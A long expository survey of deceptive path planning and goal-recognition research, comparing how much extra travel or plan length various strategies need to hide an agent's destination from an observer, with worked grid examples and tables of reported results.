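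The formula for β fails on one-way streets because its derivation assumes that a trip costs the same in both directions. Suppose two one-way streets lead out of a junction 5 km from the start, each with a goal 1 km along it, and the drive from one goal to the other is 20 km. The formula gives β = (20 + 6 − 6)/2 = 10 km, but the goals tie at the junction, 1 km from the real goal. The limit on the decoy's log-odds still holds, because it uses only trips from the start to a goal. It also applies to plans with irreversible steps, such as breaking the only glass in the kitchen, as long as n describes the whole situation and not just the agent's location.

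### More goals and unequal expectations

Adding a possible goal can only reduce β or leave it unchanged, so it never shortens the distance the agent can cover while hiding its goal. Extra decoys in the same direction also make a detour more effective. With one decoy and λ = 1, two extra moves can reduce the belief in the real goal to 12% at best. With four decoys that all gain as much as possible from the same detour, those two moves can reduce it to 3%.

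The limit on the log-odds applies to each decoy separately. On a shortest route, no decoy can become more likely relative to the real goal, so the observer's belief in the real goal can't fall below its starting value. If the convoy has five equally likely destinations, it can at best hold that belief at 20% without taking a longer route.

The observer may also have reasons to expect one goal before the agent moves. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, include such expectations by multiplying each goal's exponential weight by its prior probability, meaning its probability before any observation. Their cost is based on squared speed rather than distance, but prior probabilities enter the calculation in the same way for an observer who counts moves. The limit becomes

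log-odds of the decoy at n ≤ ln(prior odds of the decoy) + λ × extra cost

If the observer starts out believing that the decoy is three times as likely as the real goal, the agent can keep the observer's belief in the decoy at 75% for free by walking along row 0. The observer already held this false belief, and the agent avoids correcting it.

If the real goal instead starts out three times as likely as the decoy, no point on the route along row 0 is deceptive, and the observer gives the real goal a 75% probability as far as (10,0). With λ = 1, the agent can still deceive the observer by taking row −1, which adds two moves and raises the decoy's probability to 71%. The radius around the real goal grows from 4 to about 4.5, so the nearest deceptive square is now (10,−1), 5 moves from the goal.

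Masters and Sardina point out that unequal expectations can put the start inside a goal's radius, making that goal the most likely before the agent has moved. The agent may then be unable to hide it, however long a route it takes. With λ = 0.1 and the same expectations, the observer still assigns the real goal a probability of 57% when the agent is standing on the decoy, and no other square on the map would make that probability lower.

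## What experiments have measured on maps and in other tasks

Keeping the goals tied as far as (10,0) adds nothing to the trip on the open grid, but lengthens it by 57% when a block fills the middle. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary maps, where walls and goals can be anywhere. To measure how much hiding a goal lengthens the trip on such maps, researchers have compared deceptive routes with the shortest ones on maps from video games. They have also tested deception in tasks that don't involve a map.

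### Four ways across a game map

Masters and Sardina took 50 problems on two maps from the Moving AI benchmarks, a public collection for comparing pathfinding programs. They added three possible goals at random locations to each problem. For each problem, they computed four deceptive paths and used A*, a standard search method, to find the shortest path.

The planner first chooses the decoy with the smallest β. It then finds the tie point between that decoy and the real goal, which is (10,0) on the grid from the earlier examples.

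In the simplest strategy, the agent takes a shortest path to the decoy and then goes on to the real goal. In another, it skips the decoy and takes a shortest path to the tie point, then a shortest path from there to the real goal. No route through the tie point is shorter, but the agent may reveal its goal before it gets there.

Masters and Sardina tried two ways of reducing that risk. A* explores positions in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to go. In one version, whenever a position seems closer to the real goal than to the decoy, the planner multiplies the estimate by a constant greater than 1, which steers the search towards the decoy's side. The other, stricter version works out the observer's beliefs at each position, discards every position where the real goal is the most likely, and finds the lowest-cost path to the tie point through the remaining positions.

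Masters and Sardina tested each path by cutting it off at the radius of maximum probability, inside which every path is truthful, and checking the observer's beliefs at six points along the remaining part. The percentages on the right are the share of the 50 paths that were deceptive at each point.

| Route | Mean cost | Extra cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
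| Shortest path | 215.9 | 0% | 78% | 68% | 40% | 32% | 22% | 12% |
| Through the decoy | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Through the tie point | 245.2 | 14% | 92% | 88% | 76% | 72% | 62% | 74% |
| Through the tie point, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 14% | 90% | 90% | 72% | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| Through the tie point, avoiding truthful positions | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

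Two strategies were deceptive at every checkpoint, which follows from how they work. The strict search can't use a truthful position. The other strategy first takes a shortest path to the decoy. Each unit of distance on that path brings the agent one unit closer to the decoy and at most one unit closer to the real goal, so the real goal can't become the more likely destination. Nor can it on the way back, until the agent has passed the tie point. Nobody could have worked out the strategies' costs in advance, which were 74% for one and 15% for the other.

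The strict search's paths were only 3.5 units longer than the direct routes through the tie point, a difference of 1.6% of the shortest path. The extra distance seems worthwhile, since 38% of the direct routes had already made the real goal the likeliest at the 90% checkpoint. The share of deceptive paths then rose again, from 62% to 74%, so some agents must have revealed their goal and hidden it again. That works against an observer who considers only the current position, but a person would probably remember the earlier part of the path. Leaning towards the decoy didn't clearly help, since it gave better results at two checkpoints and worse ones at four.

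Many of the shortest paths were also deceptive, with 78% still hiding the goal a tenth of the way to the radius and 40% halfway there. An agent therefore gets some secrecy without trying to deceive, and the extra 15% provides the rest.

The strict search took about 7,000 times as long as finding the shortest path (1,424 versus 0.2, apparently in seconds) because the program had no heatmap.

The 15% figure may not be typical, because it comes from only fifty problems on two maps and depends on where the random decoys fell. In an open field, two equally distant goals would have to be about 17 degrees apart for the route through the tie point to add the same 14% as it did here. Masters and Sardina also give only averages. Fifty similar trips would average 15% longer if each were 15% longer, or if 25 were no longer and 25 were 30% longer. That difference matters when an agent is planning a single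 trip.

### An observer who remembers the route

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, ran the same strategies on an 11-by-11 grid with one decoy and found much higher costs. The shortest path cost 8.24. Going through the decoy cost 15.66, or 90% more, and each of the three routes through the tie point cost 13.07, or 59% more. These figures come from a single layout, so they don't contradict the average of 15%, but they show how far one map can be from that average.

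Xu and colleagues also tested their own planners, which maximise the total deception along a path within a distance limit. They set the limit at 13.07 to match the routes through the tie point. A planner that aimed for exaggeration used the full distance and was deceptive at every checkpoint, as was one that gave equal weight to exaggeration and ambiguity. The planner that aimed only for ambiguity produced a path of length 11.07, which is 34% longer than the shortest path. It was no longer deceptive three quarters of the way to the last deceptive point.

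The 34% probably overstates how much extra distance ambiguity required on this map. The path began with a loop, and the extra distance of 2.83 equals the length of two diagonal moves, consistent with one step out and one step back. Without the loop, the agent would have been on a shortest path. The planner had to maximize total deception within the limit, so it used spare distance near the start, where the goals are hard to tell apart.

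Xu and colleagues used a goal recognition program that uses the agent's earlier moves as well as its current position. On the small grid, the program's estimate for the real goal rose sharply as soon as the agent left the decoy, after step 8. The position-only observer would have rated the decoy more likely until the tie point.

The same thing happened on four larger maps from the Moving AI collection, with two to five possible goals. Xu and colleagues divided each path into five stages and measured the program's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. For shortest paths, accuracy passed 0.8 by the second stage. Going through the decoy was the most deceptive strategy over the first two stages, but from the fourth stage onward, it lost its effect faster than any other strategy. Of Masters and Sardina's four strategies, the strict search performed best overall.

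The trip through the decoy therefore seems to offer too little deception for its path cost. It has the highest cost of any strategy in both experiments, and an observer with a memory recognizes the deception when the agent turns back. The agent must still travel the whole distance from the decoy to the real goal, with its goal now exposed.

The ambiguous planner hid its goal better as Xu and colleagues added possible goals. With the same distance limit as the direct route through the tie point, the program's accuracy against this planner was about 0.8 with two goals and below 0.5 with five. With more than three goals, the ambiguous planner deceived the program better than the strict search did.

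### Keys, blocks and parcels

Price and colleagues tested deception in three kinds of task, with ten problems in each and three possible goals per problem. In grid navigation, the agent may have to collect keys and open padlocks. In block stacking, a robot hand stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In package delivery, trucks and planes carry parcels between places. Every action has a cost of 1.

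Price and colleagues compared strategies based on landmarks with the baseline, which was again to achieve a decoy goal first. A landmark is something that every plan for a goal has to achieve, such as picking up the only key to a locked room. If two goals share landmarks, an agent working on the shared ones could be pursuing either goal.

They illustrate four landmark strategies with the robot from the earlier padlock example, whose honest plan takes 24 steps. In the first three, the robot picks the decoy that shares the most landmarks with the real goal. The plan takes 48 steps if the robot achieves that decoy completely before turning to the real goal, 30 if it first achieves only the shared landmarks, and 36 if it also achieves the landmarks that only the decoy needs. In the fourth, the robot achieves only the real goal's landmarks, in order of how many goals require them, which takes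 34 steps.

Other strategies send the agent to a state between the goals, such as the centroid, which has the lowest average cost to the goals, or the minimum covering state, which minimizes the distance to the farthest goal. The planner can calculate each state from all the goals, the decoys alone, or just the real goal and the goal nearest the start. With only two goals, the minimum covering state is a midpoint between them. The agent follows an optimal plan to the chosen state, then another to the real goal.

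Price and colleagues then fed the plans to two goal recognition programs, one action at a time. One program, Mirroring, is inspired by how people recognise goals. The other adds landmarks to the same method and did better on honest plans. They measured the share of each plan during which a program failed to rank the real goal first.

The table compares honest plans with plans that pass through the decoy and plans that pass through the midpoint between the real goal and the goal nearest the start. The last column is the average plan length multiplied by the average share of the plan in which the stronger program was right. It is only a rough number of steps, but it corrects for longer plans, which can hide the goal for a larger share of their length without bringing the agent any closer to it unseen.

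| Task | Plan | Mean steps | Extra cost | Simpler program wrong | Stronger program wrong | Steps with stronger program right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | Honest | 6.8 | 0% | 72% | 31% | 4.7 |
| Grid navigation | Through the midpoint | 8.2 | 21% | 85% | 75% | 2.1 |
| Grid navigation | Through the decoy | 14.0 | 106% | 92% | 83% | 2.4 |
| Block stacking | Honest | 8.0 | 0% | 54% | 33% | 5.4 |
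| Block stacking | Through the midpoint | 12.0 | 50% | 65% | 41% | 7.1 |
| Block stacking | Through the decoy | 17.7 | 121% | 87% | 79% | 3.7 |
| Package delivery | Honest | 13.7 | 0% | 44% | 40% | 8.2 |
| Package delivery | Through the midpoint | 16.0 | 17% | 69% | 54% | 7.4 |
| Package delivery | Through the decoy | 21.3 | 55% | 90% | 91% | 1.9 |

On grids, the midpoint was clearly the better choice, because it lengthened the path by a fifth as much as the decoy did and left the agent exposed for about as few steps. It achieved much less in the other two tasks. In package delivery, it made plans 17% longer and raised the share of the plan in which the stronger program was wrong from 40% to 54%. In block stacking, it made plans 50% longer and raised that share from 33% to 41%. Because of the added length, the stronger program was right for more steps on these block-stacking plans than on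 honest ones.

Among the 13 strategies that kept the stronger program wrong for at least three quarters of the plan, the smallest addition to the plan was 21% on grids, 55% in package delivery and 121% in block stacking. For an improvement of at least 10 percentage points over an honest plan, the smallest addition was 17% in package delivery and 40% in block stacking.

Going through the decoy added 7.2 steps in grid navigation, 7.6 in package delivery and 9.7 in block stacking. Percentages exaggerate the difference between the first two tasks: the increase looks half as large for delivery mainly because its honest plans were twice as long.

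Price and colleagues found that costlier plans were generally more deceptive in all three tasks, but there were exceptions. In package delivery, going through the minimum covering state of the two decoys added 18% to the plan's cost, but the stronger program was wrong for only 34% of the plan, compared with 40% for an honest plan. Going through the centroid of all the goals added 22% and raised the share only to 41%, even though these plans had some of the highest deception scores in the experiment.

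Landmarks helped hide the goal mostly when the agent went on to achieve the decoy as well. In package delivery, achieving only the shared landmarks first made plans 28% longer. The simpler program was wrong for 64% of the plan instead of 44%, but the stronger one did exactly as well as on honest plans. The stronger program also uses landmarks, so this strategy may be a poor choice against it. On the grids, the same strategy produced plans of the same average length as the honest ones and did not change either program's accuracy, perhaps because the goals had no keys in common.

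Finding a state between the goals also takes computing time. Even on very small problems, the midpoint plans took an average of 18 seconds to compute on grids and 66 seconds in package delivery, while honest plans took less than a second.

### Why navigation is a favourable case

A grid can offer many equally short routes between two points. There are 1,001 from (0,0) to (10,4), each with ten moves to the right and four up in a different order. An honest planner can return any of them, and a deceptive planner can choose the one that makes all four upward moves last without lengthening its path.

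In Price and colleagues' results, a plan on an ordinary grid has a deception score of 0.5 if it has extra steps and 0 if it doesn't. The midpoint plans averaged 0.10, which suggests that only two of the ten had extra steps, 14 in total, and the other eight had none. Yet the stronger program's error rate was 44 percentage points higher on the midpoint plans than on the honest ones. Even if its error rate on the two longer plans rose from 0 to 100%, the rate on the other eight must have risen by about 30 points on average.

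So the average of 21% is misleading in both directions. Most of these agents probably paid nothing, and a couple paid a lot.

The choice of midpoint also mattered. When the planner used the centroid of the same two goals, the plans were as short as honest ones and neither program did worse. With two goals, every position on a shortest route between them has the same average distance to the two goals. The real goal is one of these positions, so a plan "through the centroid" may simply be a plan to the goal.

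Block stacking gives the agent much less choice. Suppose the blocks C, A, T and R are on a table and a robot hand has to spell CAT, reading down the pile, while the decoy is CAR. The only four-step plan is to pick up A, put it on T, pick up C and put it on A. Picking up A is also the first step towards CAR, but putting it on T reveals the word. The robot can therefore hide its goal for one step out of four without taking extra steps, compared with ten out of 14 on the grid.

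To do better, the robot can put A on R first and then move it to T. This takes six steps, two of them extra. With λ = 1, the naive observer gives CAR a probability of 88% while A is on R, the same probability that two extra moves can produce on the grid. But the plan is so short that two extra steps lengthen it by 50%, the effect lasts for only one step, and the robot has to undo its work. If it spells CAR completely before taking the pile apart, it needs ten steps, or 150% more.

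Package delivery falls somewhere in between. If a parcel has to leave the city by air, every destination requires the same drive to the airport, so the plans for all the goals can start the same way without extra steps. Once the parcel is on a plane to one city, changing its destination requires another flight. Price and colleagues note that tasks of this kind typically have fewer optimal plans than path-planning tasks.

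How hard it is to hide a goal depends as much on the goals as on the type of task. If the decoy were BAT instead of CAR, the robot could put A on T without revealing its goal, so half of its plan would be ambiguous with no extra moves. Hiding a goal on a map can be just as hard as with a pile of blocks when only one road leads to each goal.

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, studied the opposite problem of making a plan's goal easy to recognise. In several standard planning tasks, making the goal clearer also generally made the plans less efficient, and some tasks offered less room for clarity than others. A planner needs alternative plans to choose from, whether it is revealing its goal or hiding it.

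The honest baseline is also less certain when many plans are equally good. Masters and Sardina's 78% and Price and colleagues' 31% each depend on which shortest plan the search program happened to return. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that all existing goal recognition datasets are biased in this way, because similar planning programs generated them. When they produced several different plans for each goal, a leading recognition program became much less reliable if given only a few of the actions. An honest agent with unusual habits might therefore have a goal that is harder to recognize than these baselines indicate, and deliberate deception would then add less to the difficulty.

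### Hiding a stop along the way

Sometimes the destination is known and the agent wants to hide a place it visits on the way, such as a depot where a truck drops off cargo. Takahashi and Fukunaga (2024), in *On the Transit Obfuscation Problem*, measured the cost of hiding such a place from a much better-informed observer, who sees the whole path, knows the map and can run the agent's planning program.

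Before the trip, their planner sorts the possible stops into groups. The agent then takes the shortest route that passes every stop in the group containing the real one. The planner would return this route for any stop in the group, so the observer can't tell which one the agent needed, even after the trip.

Takahashi and Fukunaga tested the method on six game maps, with five pairs of start and destination on each. They compared each path with the shortest one that passes the real stop. With groups of at least two stops, the paths were 20% longer on average. This rose to 47% when the stops in a group had to be at least ten moves apart, which makes it harder for an opponent to block them all. With groups of at least three, the paths were 62% longer on average, or 108% longer with the same minimum distance.

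When the planner paired stops at random, the average extra cost was between 43% and 71%, depending on the number of possible stops. Searching for the lowest-cost grouping reduced it to between 19% and 23%.

The 20% for the grouped route is close to the 15% that Masters and Sardina measured for destinations, but the grouped route gives stronger secrecy. It hides the stop permanently, even from an observer who knows the method, whereas the strict search fools a naive observer until the agent nears its goal. Hiding a stop is also more demanding, because the agent has to visit every decoy stop, while a decoy destination only has to seem likely.

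Letting the agent view a stop from a distance, as a surveillance drone might, doesn't always reduce the percentage of extra travel needed to hide its goal. With a view of ten squares, the extra travel fell to 15% for pairs of stops but rose to 149% for three stops at least ten moves apart. The wider view also shortens the trip the agent would take without hiding its goal, so the same detour can be a larger percentage of that trip.

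### What newer tests add

Recent work has concentrated on harder opponents and reports less about cost. Cao and colleagues planned routes for agents that could move in eight directions on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with five possible goals. They describe the paths of their most deceptive agent as "slightly longer" than those of the alternatives and show the lengths only in a graph. They ran each experiment 100 times, which averages out chance in the learning process, but they used only five arrangements of start and goals for each type of map.

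In most of the destination experiments above, the observer also only watches. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), the observer can place an obstacle where it will add the most to the agent's trip. On two small grid problems, methods designed for a passive observer were poorly suited to this one. Any detour the observer forces on the agent is then part of what the deceptive route adds to the trip, but a comparison with the shortest path on an unchanged map leaves it out.

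## How much more hiding a larger budget buys

A driver with half a tank of petrol or an appointment to keep knows how much extra travel is affordable, and wants to know how much hiding it will pay for. The deception budget is the most extra cost that the agent may spend. With a budget of B, the agent may use any plan that satisfies

cost of the plan ≤ optimal cost + B

On the open grid, the real goal is 14 moves away, so a budget of 2 allows plans of up to 16 moves. A budget of 8 is just enough to reach the goal by way of the decoy. An odd budget gives the agent no more options than the even budget just below it, because extra moves on this grid come in pairs.

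### Goals that the observer can't rule out

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, measured how many steps an agent can take with its goal hidden under a given budget. Their observer knows the map, the goals and the budgets. It rules out each goal that the agent can no longer reach within the budget for that goal, and doesn't rank the rest. The agent's goal stays hidden as long as at least two goals are left. Worst-case distinctiveness is the largest number of steps that any agent can take in a given environment before only one goal is left.

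Suppose the agent has walked 6 moves to (5,1). The decoy at (10,−4) is 10 moves away, so an agent going there would travel 16 moves in all, two more than the shortest route. An observer who assumes that agents always take a shortest route would rule out the decoy, but one who allows for two wasted moves can't, even though the naive observer with λ = 1 would already assign the real goal a probability of 88%.

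This observer never reconsiders a goal it has ruled out, so once hiding ends, it cannot resume. An observer who ranks goals by likelihood can favour the real goal at one step and stop favouring it at the next. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) note in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* that their methods for calculating worst-case distinctiveness may therefore give wrong answers for observers like Ramírez and Geffner's.

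Keren and colleagues studied two settings. In the more general one, every agent may exceed the optimal cost by some budget, whatever its goal. This covers visitors who don't know the building as well as people with something to hide. In the other, called bounded deception, only agents heading for one particular goal have a budget, and all other agents are efficient. The deceiver follows a shortest route to some other goal until going any further would leave too little budget to turn back.

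A larger budget never reduces worst-case distinctiveness, because it adds plans to the set the agent may use and removes none. The two plans that shared the longest beginning are still allowed, so the longest shared beginning is at least as long as before. This doesn't establish how much a larger budget helps, or whether it helps at all.

### Ten steps plus the budget, or plus half of it

On the open grid, the answer takes a little arithmetic. Suppose every agent has a budget of B, and the agent has taken L steps and is now at n. Both goals are still possible only if

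L + optc(n, real goal) ≤ 14 + B

L + optc(n, decoy) ≤ 14 + B

The goals are 8 moves apart, so the two remaining distances add up to at least 8. Adding the inequalities gives 2L + 8 ≤ 28 + 2B, or L ≤ 10 + B. When B is even, the agent can reach this limit by pacing back and forth on row 0 until it has wasted B moves, then walking on to (10,0).

Under bounded deception, an agent heading for the decoy has no budget, so the second limit is 14 instead of 14 + B. The sum then gives L ≤ 10 + B/2. To reach this limit, the agent steps down B/2 rows and walks to (10,−B/2), which keeps it on a shortest route to the decoy. With a budget of 8, it arrives at the decoy after 14 steps. A larger budget can't increase L, because an agent really heading for the decoy would have stopped there.

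| Budget | Hidden steps if everyone may deviate | Hidden steps if only the deceiver may | Deceiver's distance to the real goal when hiding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 | 18 | 14 | 8 |

The extra hidden steps don't bring the agent any closer to its real goal. If everyone may deviate, the longest hidden path always ends at (10,0), 4 moves short. Under bounded deception the agent ends up further away. Its first step back from (10,−B/2) gives it away, since no efficient agent heading for the decoy would turn round there. A convoy that spends the full budget of 8 stays hidden for 14 steps instead of 10, but an assassin who waits for certainty then has 8 moves in which to act instead of 4. (The naive observer would not notice the turn.)

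The agent can get closer to its goal while hidden, without taking any extra moves, because the observer knows that other agents wander. Suppose every agent has a budget of 2 and this one takes a shortest route along row 0 and up to (10,1). It has walked 11 moves and the decoy is 5 moves behind it, so an agent heading for the decoy could still get there in 16. If every agent had a budget of 8, this one could follow the route all the way to its goal, and the observer couldn't rule out the decoy until it stopped.

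On any map with two goals where every trip costs the same in both directions and each step costs 1, the number of hidden steps is at most (a + b − c)/2 plus half the sum of the two agents' budgets. Here a and b are the optimal costs from the start to the two goals, and c is the optimal cost between the goals. On the open grid, the agent reaches this limit with every even budget up to 8, but obstacles can keep it far below the limit.

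In this example, the grid has the solid block in columns 1 to 9 and rows −3 to 3, and only the deceiver has a budget. Without a budget, its first step reveals the goal. Budgets of 2, 4 and 6 allow one, two and three hidden steps down the left side of the block, because each step down requires another step back up. Raising the budget from 6 to 8 adds 11 hidden steps, for a total of 14. From the block's lower left corner at (0,−4), the real goal is 18 moves away whether the agent turns back or carries on past the decoy, so once the budget is large enough to reach that corner, the remaining ten steps to the decoy use no more of it.

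### Two agents who walk together

On a larger map, or in a task with no map, a program has to find the longest shared beginning. The obvious method is to extend every path one step at a time, checking each time which goals are still within budget. That takes too long except on small problems, so Keren and colleagues turned the question into an ordinary planning problem that existing software can solve.

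The planner controls two imaginary agents, one for each goal, with a separate copy of the world for each. They begin by acting together, but the planner may split them up, after which they can only act separately. Each agent has to use exactly its optimal cost plus its budget, and can stand idle once it has reached its goal. An action taken separately costs 1. An action taken together costs the pair 2 − ε instead of 2, where ε is a tiny discount.

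With a budget of 2 for both agents on the open grid, each uses 16 time steps, so the planner minimizes 32 minus ε for every shared step. It can lower this total only by keeping the agents together longer. The plan with the lowest total has 12 shared steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 12. The discount ε must be small enough (below 1/16 here) that all the discounts together are worth less than a single action. Otherwise, the agents might exceed their limits to get more discounts. With more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for every pair and keeps the highest answer.

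Keren and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task from Ramírez and Geffner's collection: 72 problems in grid navigation, 40 on grids with keys and locked doors, 57 in block stacking and 40 in logistics, where vehicles deliver parcels. Each problem had two goals. Budgets ran from 1 to 7 steps, except in logistics, where the planner could handle no more than 3 and they had to simplify each goal to a single condition.

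Worst-case distinctiveness rose steadily with the budget in all four kinds of task. As on the open grid, it was consistently higher when everyone could deviate than when only the deceiver could. The curves show averages, which can hide jumps like the one beside the block. Keren and colleagues say that a larger budget raised worst-case distinctiveness for most of the problems, so it presumably had no effect in some.

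Accounting for budgets makes the calculation much slower. For block stacking, the quickest method took about a second on average when all agents were efficient. When all agents could deviate, the better of the two methods averaged more than six minutes on the problems it solved, and it failed to solve a fifth of the problems within half an hour. The delay matters less than it would for an agent in a hurry, since whoever runs the building can do the calculation in advance.

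### A budget for every destination at once

An agent can raise its count of hidden steps by wandering, as the table shows. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, instead measure how far the agent still has to go when the observer becomes certain of its destination. Their planner produces one set of paths for all the destinations, with at least one path to each, and the agent picks at random among the paths to its own destination. The observer may know the whole set, and becomes certain only when every path that fits the agent's movements leads to the same place.

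The planner can find either the lowest cost that keeps the remaining distance below a given limit for every destination, or the smallest remaining distance for a given cost. The cost of a set of paths is how wasteful its worst path is compared with the shortest path to the same destination.

Bernardini and colleagues prove that no budget can reduce the remaining distance below a certain limit. On the open grid with two goals, that limit is 3 moves. The agent can walk along row 0 to (10,0) whichever goal it wants, and its next step, to (10,1) or (10,−1), reveals the goal. An agent with an unlimited budget could hide trips to (10,4) for longer by sometimes walking almost up to that goal before going to (10,−4). But when it turned back towards (10,−4), it would reveal that goal from further away. To protect both goals equally well, the agent needs its last fork to be near both, and the goals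 are 8 moves apart whatever its budget.

A budget becomes useful when one destination lies away from the rest. With a third goal at (−10,0), an agent that steps left from the start would reveal that goal at once, unless some paths to the other goals also begin by going left. So the planner adds paths that go left to (−6,0), turn round, and pass through (10,0) to one of the other two goals. These take 26 moves instead of 14. The trip to the third goal still takes its optimal 10 moves, so only trips to the other two goals become longer. If the agent chooses the direct and roundabout paths equally often, a trip to (10,4) takes 20 moves on average, 43% more than the minimum.

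Even so, an opponent who is willing to act without certainty doesn't have to wait for the fork. If all three goals are equally common, an agent seen walking left is heading to (−10,0) half the time.

In return, the guarantee holds against an observer who has watched many trips. In one comparison on a 10-by-10 grid with four destinations, Bernardini and colleagues compared their jointly planned paths with an equally costly set in which each path was the best for its own destination, considered alone. Once the observer had learned the second set, one of the destinations had no hidden steps left, whereas it kept all 4 with the jointly planned paths.

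They also tested the method on square grids of up to 200 by 200 and on city maps, with 4 to 12 random destinations. Each set of paths took at most about six minutes to compute on average. They then varied the permitted remaining distance on a 100-by-100 grid and a map of Shanghai. As they relaxed the limit, the cost dropped sharply at a certain threshold, where a fork that cost less to reach became acceptable. A slightly larger budget would therefore help an agent a lot if it were just short of such a threshold, but not if it were far from one. The cost also fell when the observer could see fewer places, because the agent could then switch routes unseen.

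### Spending time to spoil a guess

The benefit of a larger budget is different again if the opponent gets only one guess. *Delay-Predictability Trade-offs in Reaching a Secret Goal* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2018) analyses a game in which any place on the map may be the goal, all equally likely in the simplest case. The opponent knows the agent's strategy and sees every move, but has to guess by the time the agent reaches the goal. For example, the police may get only one chance to raid the right building, because after a raid the suspects will know that someone is watching them.

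If every place is one step from every other, the agent can pick k − 1 random places, add the real goal, and visit these k places in random order until it reaches the goal. This takes about k/2 steps on average. Even an opponent who knows the k places has only a 1 in k chance of guessing the goal, so doubling the average number of steps halves that chance.

Tsitsiklis and Xu proved that much the same trade-off holds on any connected map with two-way connections. Let w be the average number of steps that the agent is prepared to take in total, and d the largest distance between any two places. There is a strategy that keeps the opponent's chance of guessing right to at most 2/(w − d), and no strategy can push it below 1/(2w + 1). (The first bound assumes that w is no larger than the number of places.)

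The agent achieves the first bound by picking a random stretch of route that contains its goal and walking along it. It picks the stretch so that every place on it is about equally likely to be the goal. The second bound holds because an agent that arrives after w steps on average can't spread its arrival over much more than the first 2w steps, so at some moment it arrives with a probability of at least 1/(2w + 1). The opponent waits for that moment and names the place the agent has reached as the goal.

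On an 11-by-11 grid, d is 20. An average of 60 steps, 40 more than d, guarantees a risk of at most 5%. Adding another 40 steps, for an average of 100, lowers that limit by only 2.5 percentage points, to 2.5%. On the open grid, the number of extra steps needed for each additional hidden step doesn't rise in this way, but hidden steps there are worth less to begin with.

A planner can also fix the amount of hiding and accept whatever cost results. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) requires a plan whose observed traces fit at least k goals and sets no limit on the plan's cost. The observer has incomplete information. In one example, it learns that the robot is holding a block and whether that block came from the table, but not which block it is.

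This alone doesn't limit the opponent to a one-in-k chance of identifying the real goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) explains that an opponent who has the planning program can run it once for each possible goal and see which run produces the observed traces. To counter this, the robot can pick one of the k goals at random and run the program as if that goal were the real one. For each of the k goals, the program keeps a plan that fits the resulting traces, and the robot carries out the plan for its real goal. Rerunning the program then reveals only the randomly chosen goal, so the opponent's probability of being right is at most 1/k, provided that the goals are independent of one another.

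### A limit on the average

Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020), in *How to Protect Your Privacy?*, apply a budget to a secret that isn't a destination. An investor's choice of shares shows a rival what the investor believes about the market. To blur this, the investor buys a slightly worse mix of shares, on condition that

expected cost ≤ optimal cost × (1 + budget)

where the cost combines risk and return. In the main example the budget is 0.1, or 10%.

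Lourenço and colleagues compared a strict version, in which every decision must respect the limit, with a random version that must respect it only on average. A limit on the average gives the agent more freedom. On the open grid, an agent that may make 2 extra moves per trip on average could go all the way to the decoy on one trip in four, which takes 8 extra moves, and walk along row 0 on the other three. Under a strict limit of 2, it could never visit the decoy. In the investor's case, the random version hid the belief better on average at every budget they tried. It also used more of the budget, and some of its decisions exceeded the limit.

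In both versions, privacy rose with the budget and then levelled off, because the investor was already making the most misleading choice available. Similarly, the deceiver on the open grid can't mislead any further once it reaches the decoy.

### Making the map do the work

Whoever controls the building can use these calculations against the deceiver. Keren and colleagues' standard example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, at the left and right of the far side. In the 2019 version, a passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance reduces it to 0, because passengers must then step left or right at once, and efficient ones step towards their own gate. The barrier doesn't lengthen anyone's shortest route.

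The barrier fails as soon as passengers have two steps to spare. A passenger heading for the right-hand gate can step left, walk up past the barrier and step back to the middle at the far wall. This route takes six steps to reach a spot that took four without the barrier, and either gate is still within budget. With a budget of two, the worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 6 with or without the barrier. A later passage in the article says that passengers need a budget of four for the value to rise to 6, but this route needs only two. The smaller hall in the 2015 paper has the same weakness. One barrier there reduces the value from 3 to 0 for efficient passengers, but is useless once they have a budget of two.

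A barrier works against a deceiver whose budget doesn't cover the extra moves that hiding then requires. On the grid, staying hidden as far as the decoy takes 8 extra moves with or without the block, but the block removes the ten hidden steps that previously required no extra moves. It cuts the hidden steps from 13 to 3 for a deceiver with a budget of 6 and makes no difference to one with a budget of 8.

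Keren and colleagues show that three barriers bring the airport's value back to 0 for passengers with a budget of two. This can hold only if passengers cannot return to the entrance. If they can, a passenger with two spare steps can always step aside, come back and then take a shortest route to either gate, which keeps the goal hidden for two steps however many barriers there are. A guard needn't worry about those two steps, since they leave the passenger at the entrance.

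A badly placed barrier can even help the deceiver. If it cuts off every shortest route to a goal, the optimal cost goes up, and longer plans that used to exceed the limit become acceptable. Passengers heading to two gates with separate corridors might then have to share one. As long as the optimal costs stay the same, removing a connection cannot lengthen the longest shared beginning, because it only removes plans. Keren and colleagues' 2019 framework lets the designer require that all optimal costs stay the same, which they recommend for the passengers' comfort.

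In their 2015 experiments, a program had an hour per problem to search for up to four actions to remove when every agent had a budget of 4. In logistics, the limit was two actions and each agent had a budget of 2.

| Task | Problems with a reduction | Average reduction in steps | Problems searched completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 42% | 1.7 | 58% |
| Grid with keys | 61% | 2.8 | 24% |
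| Block stacking | 35% | 1.3 | 23% |
| Logistics | 87% | 4.5 | 40% |

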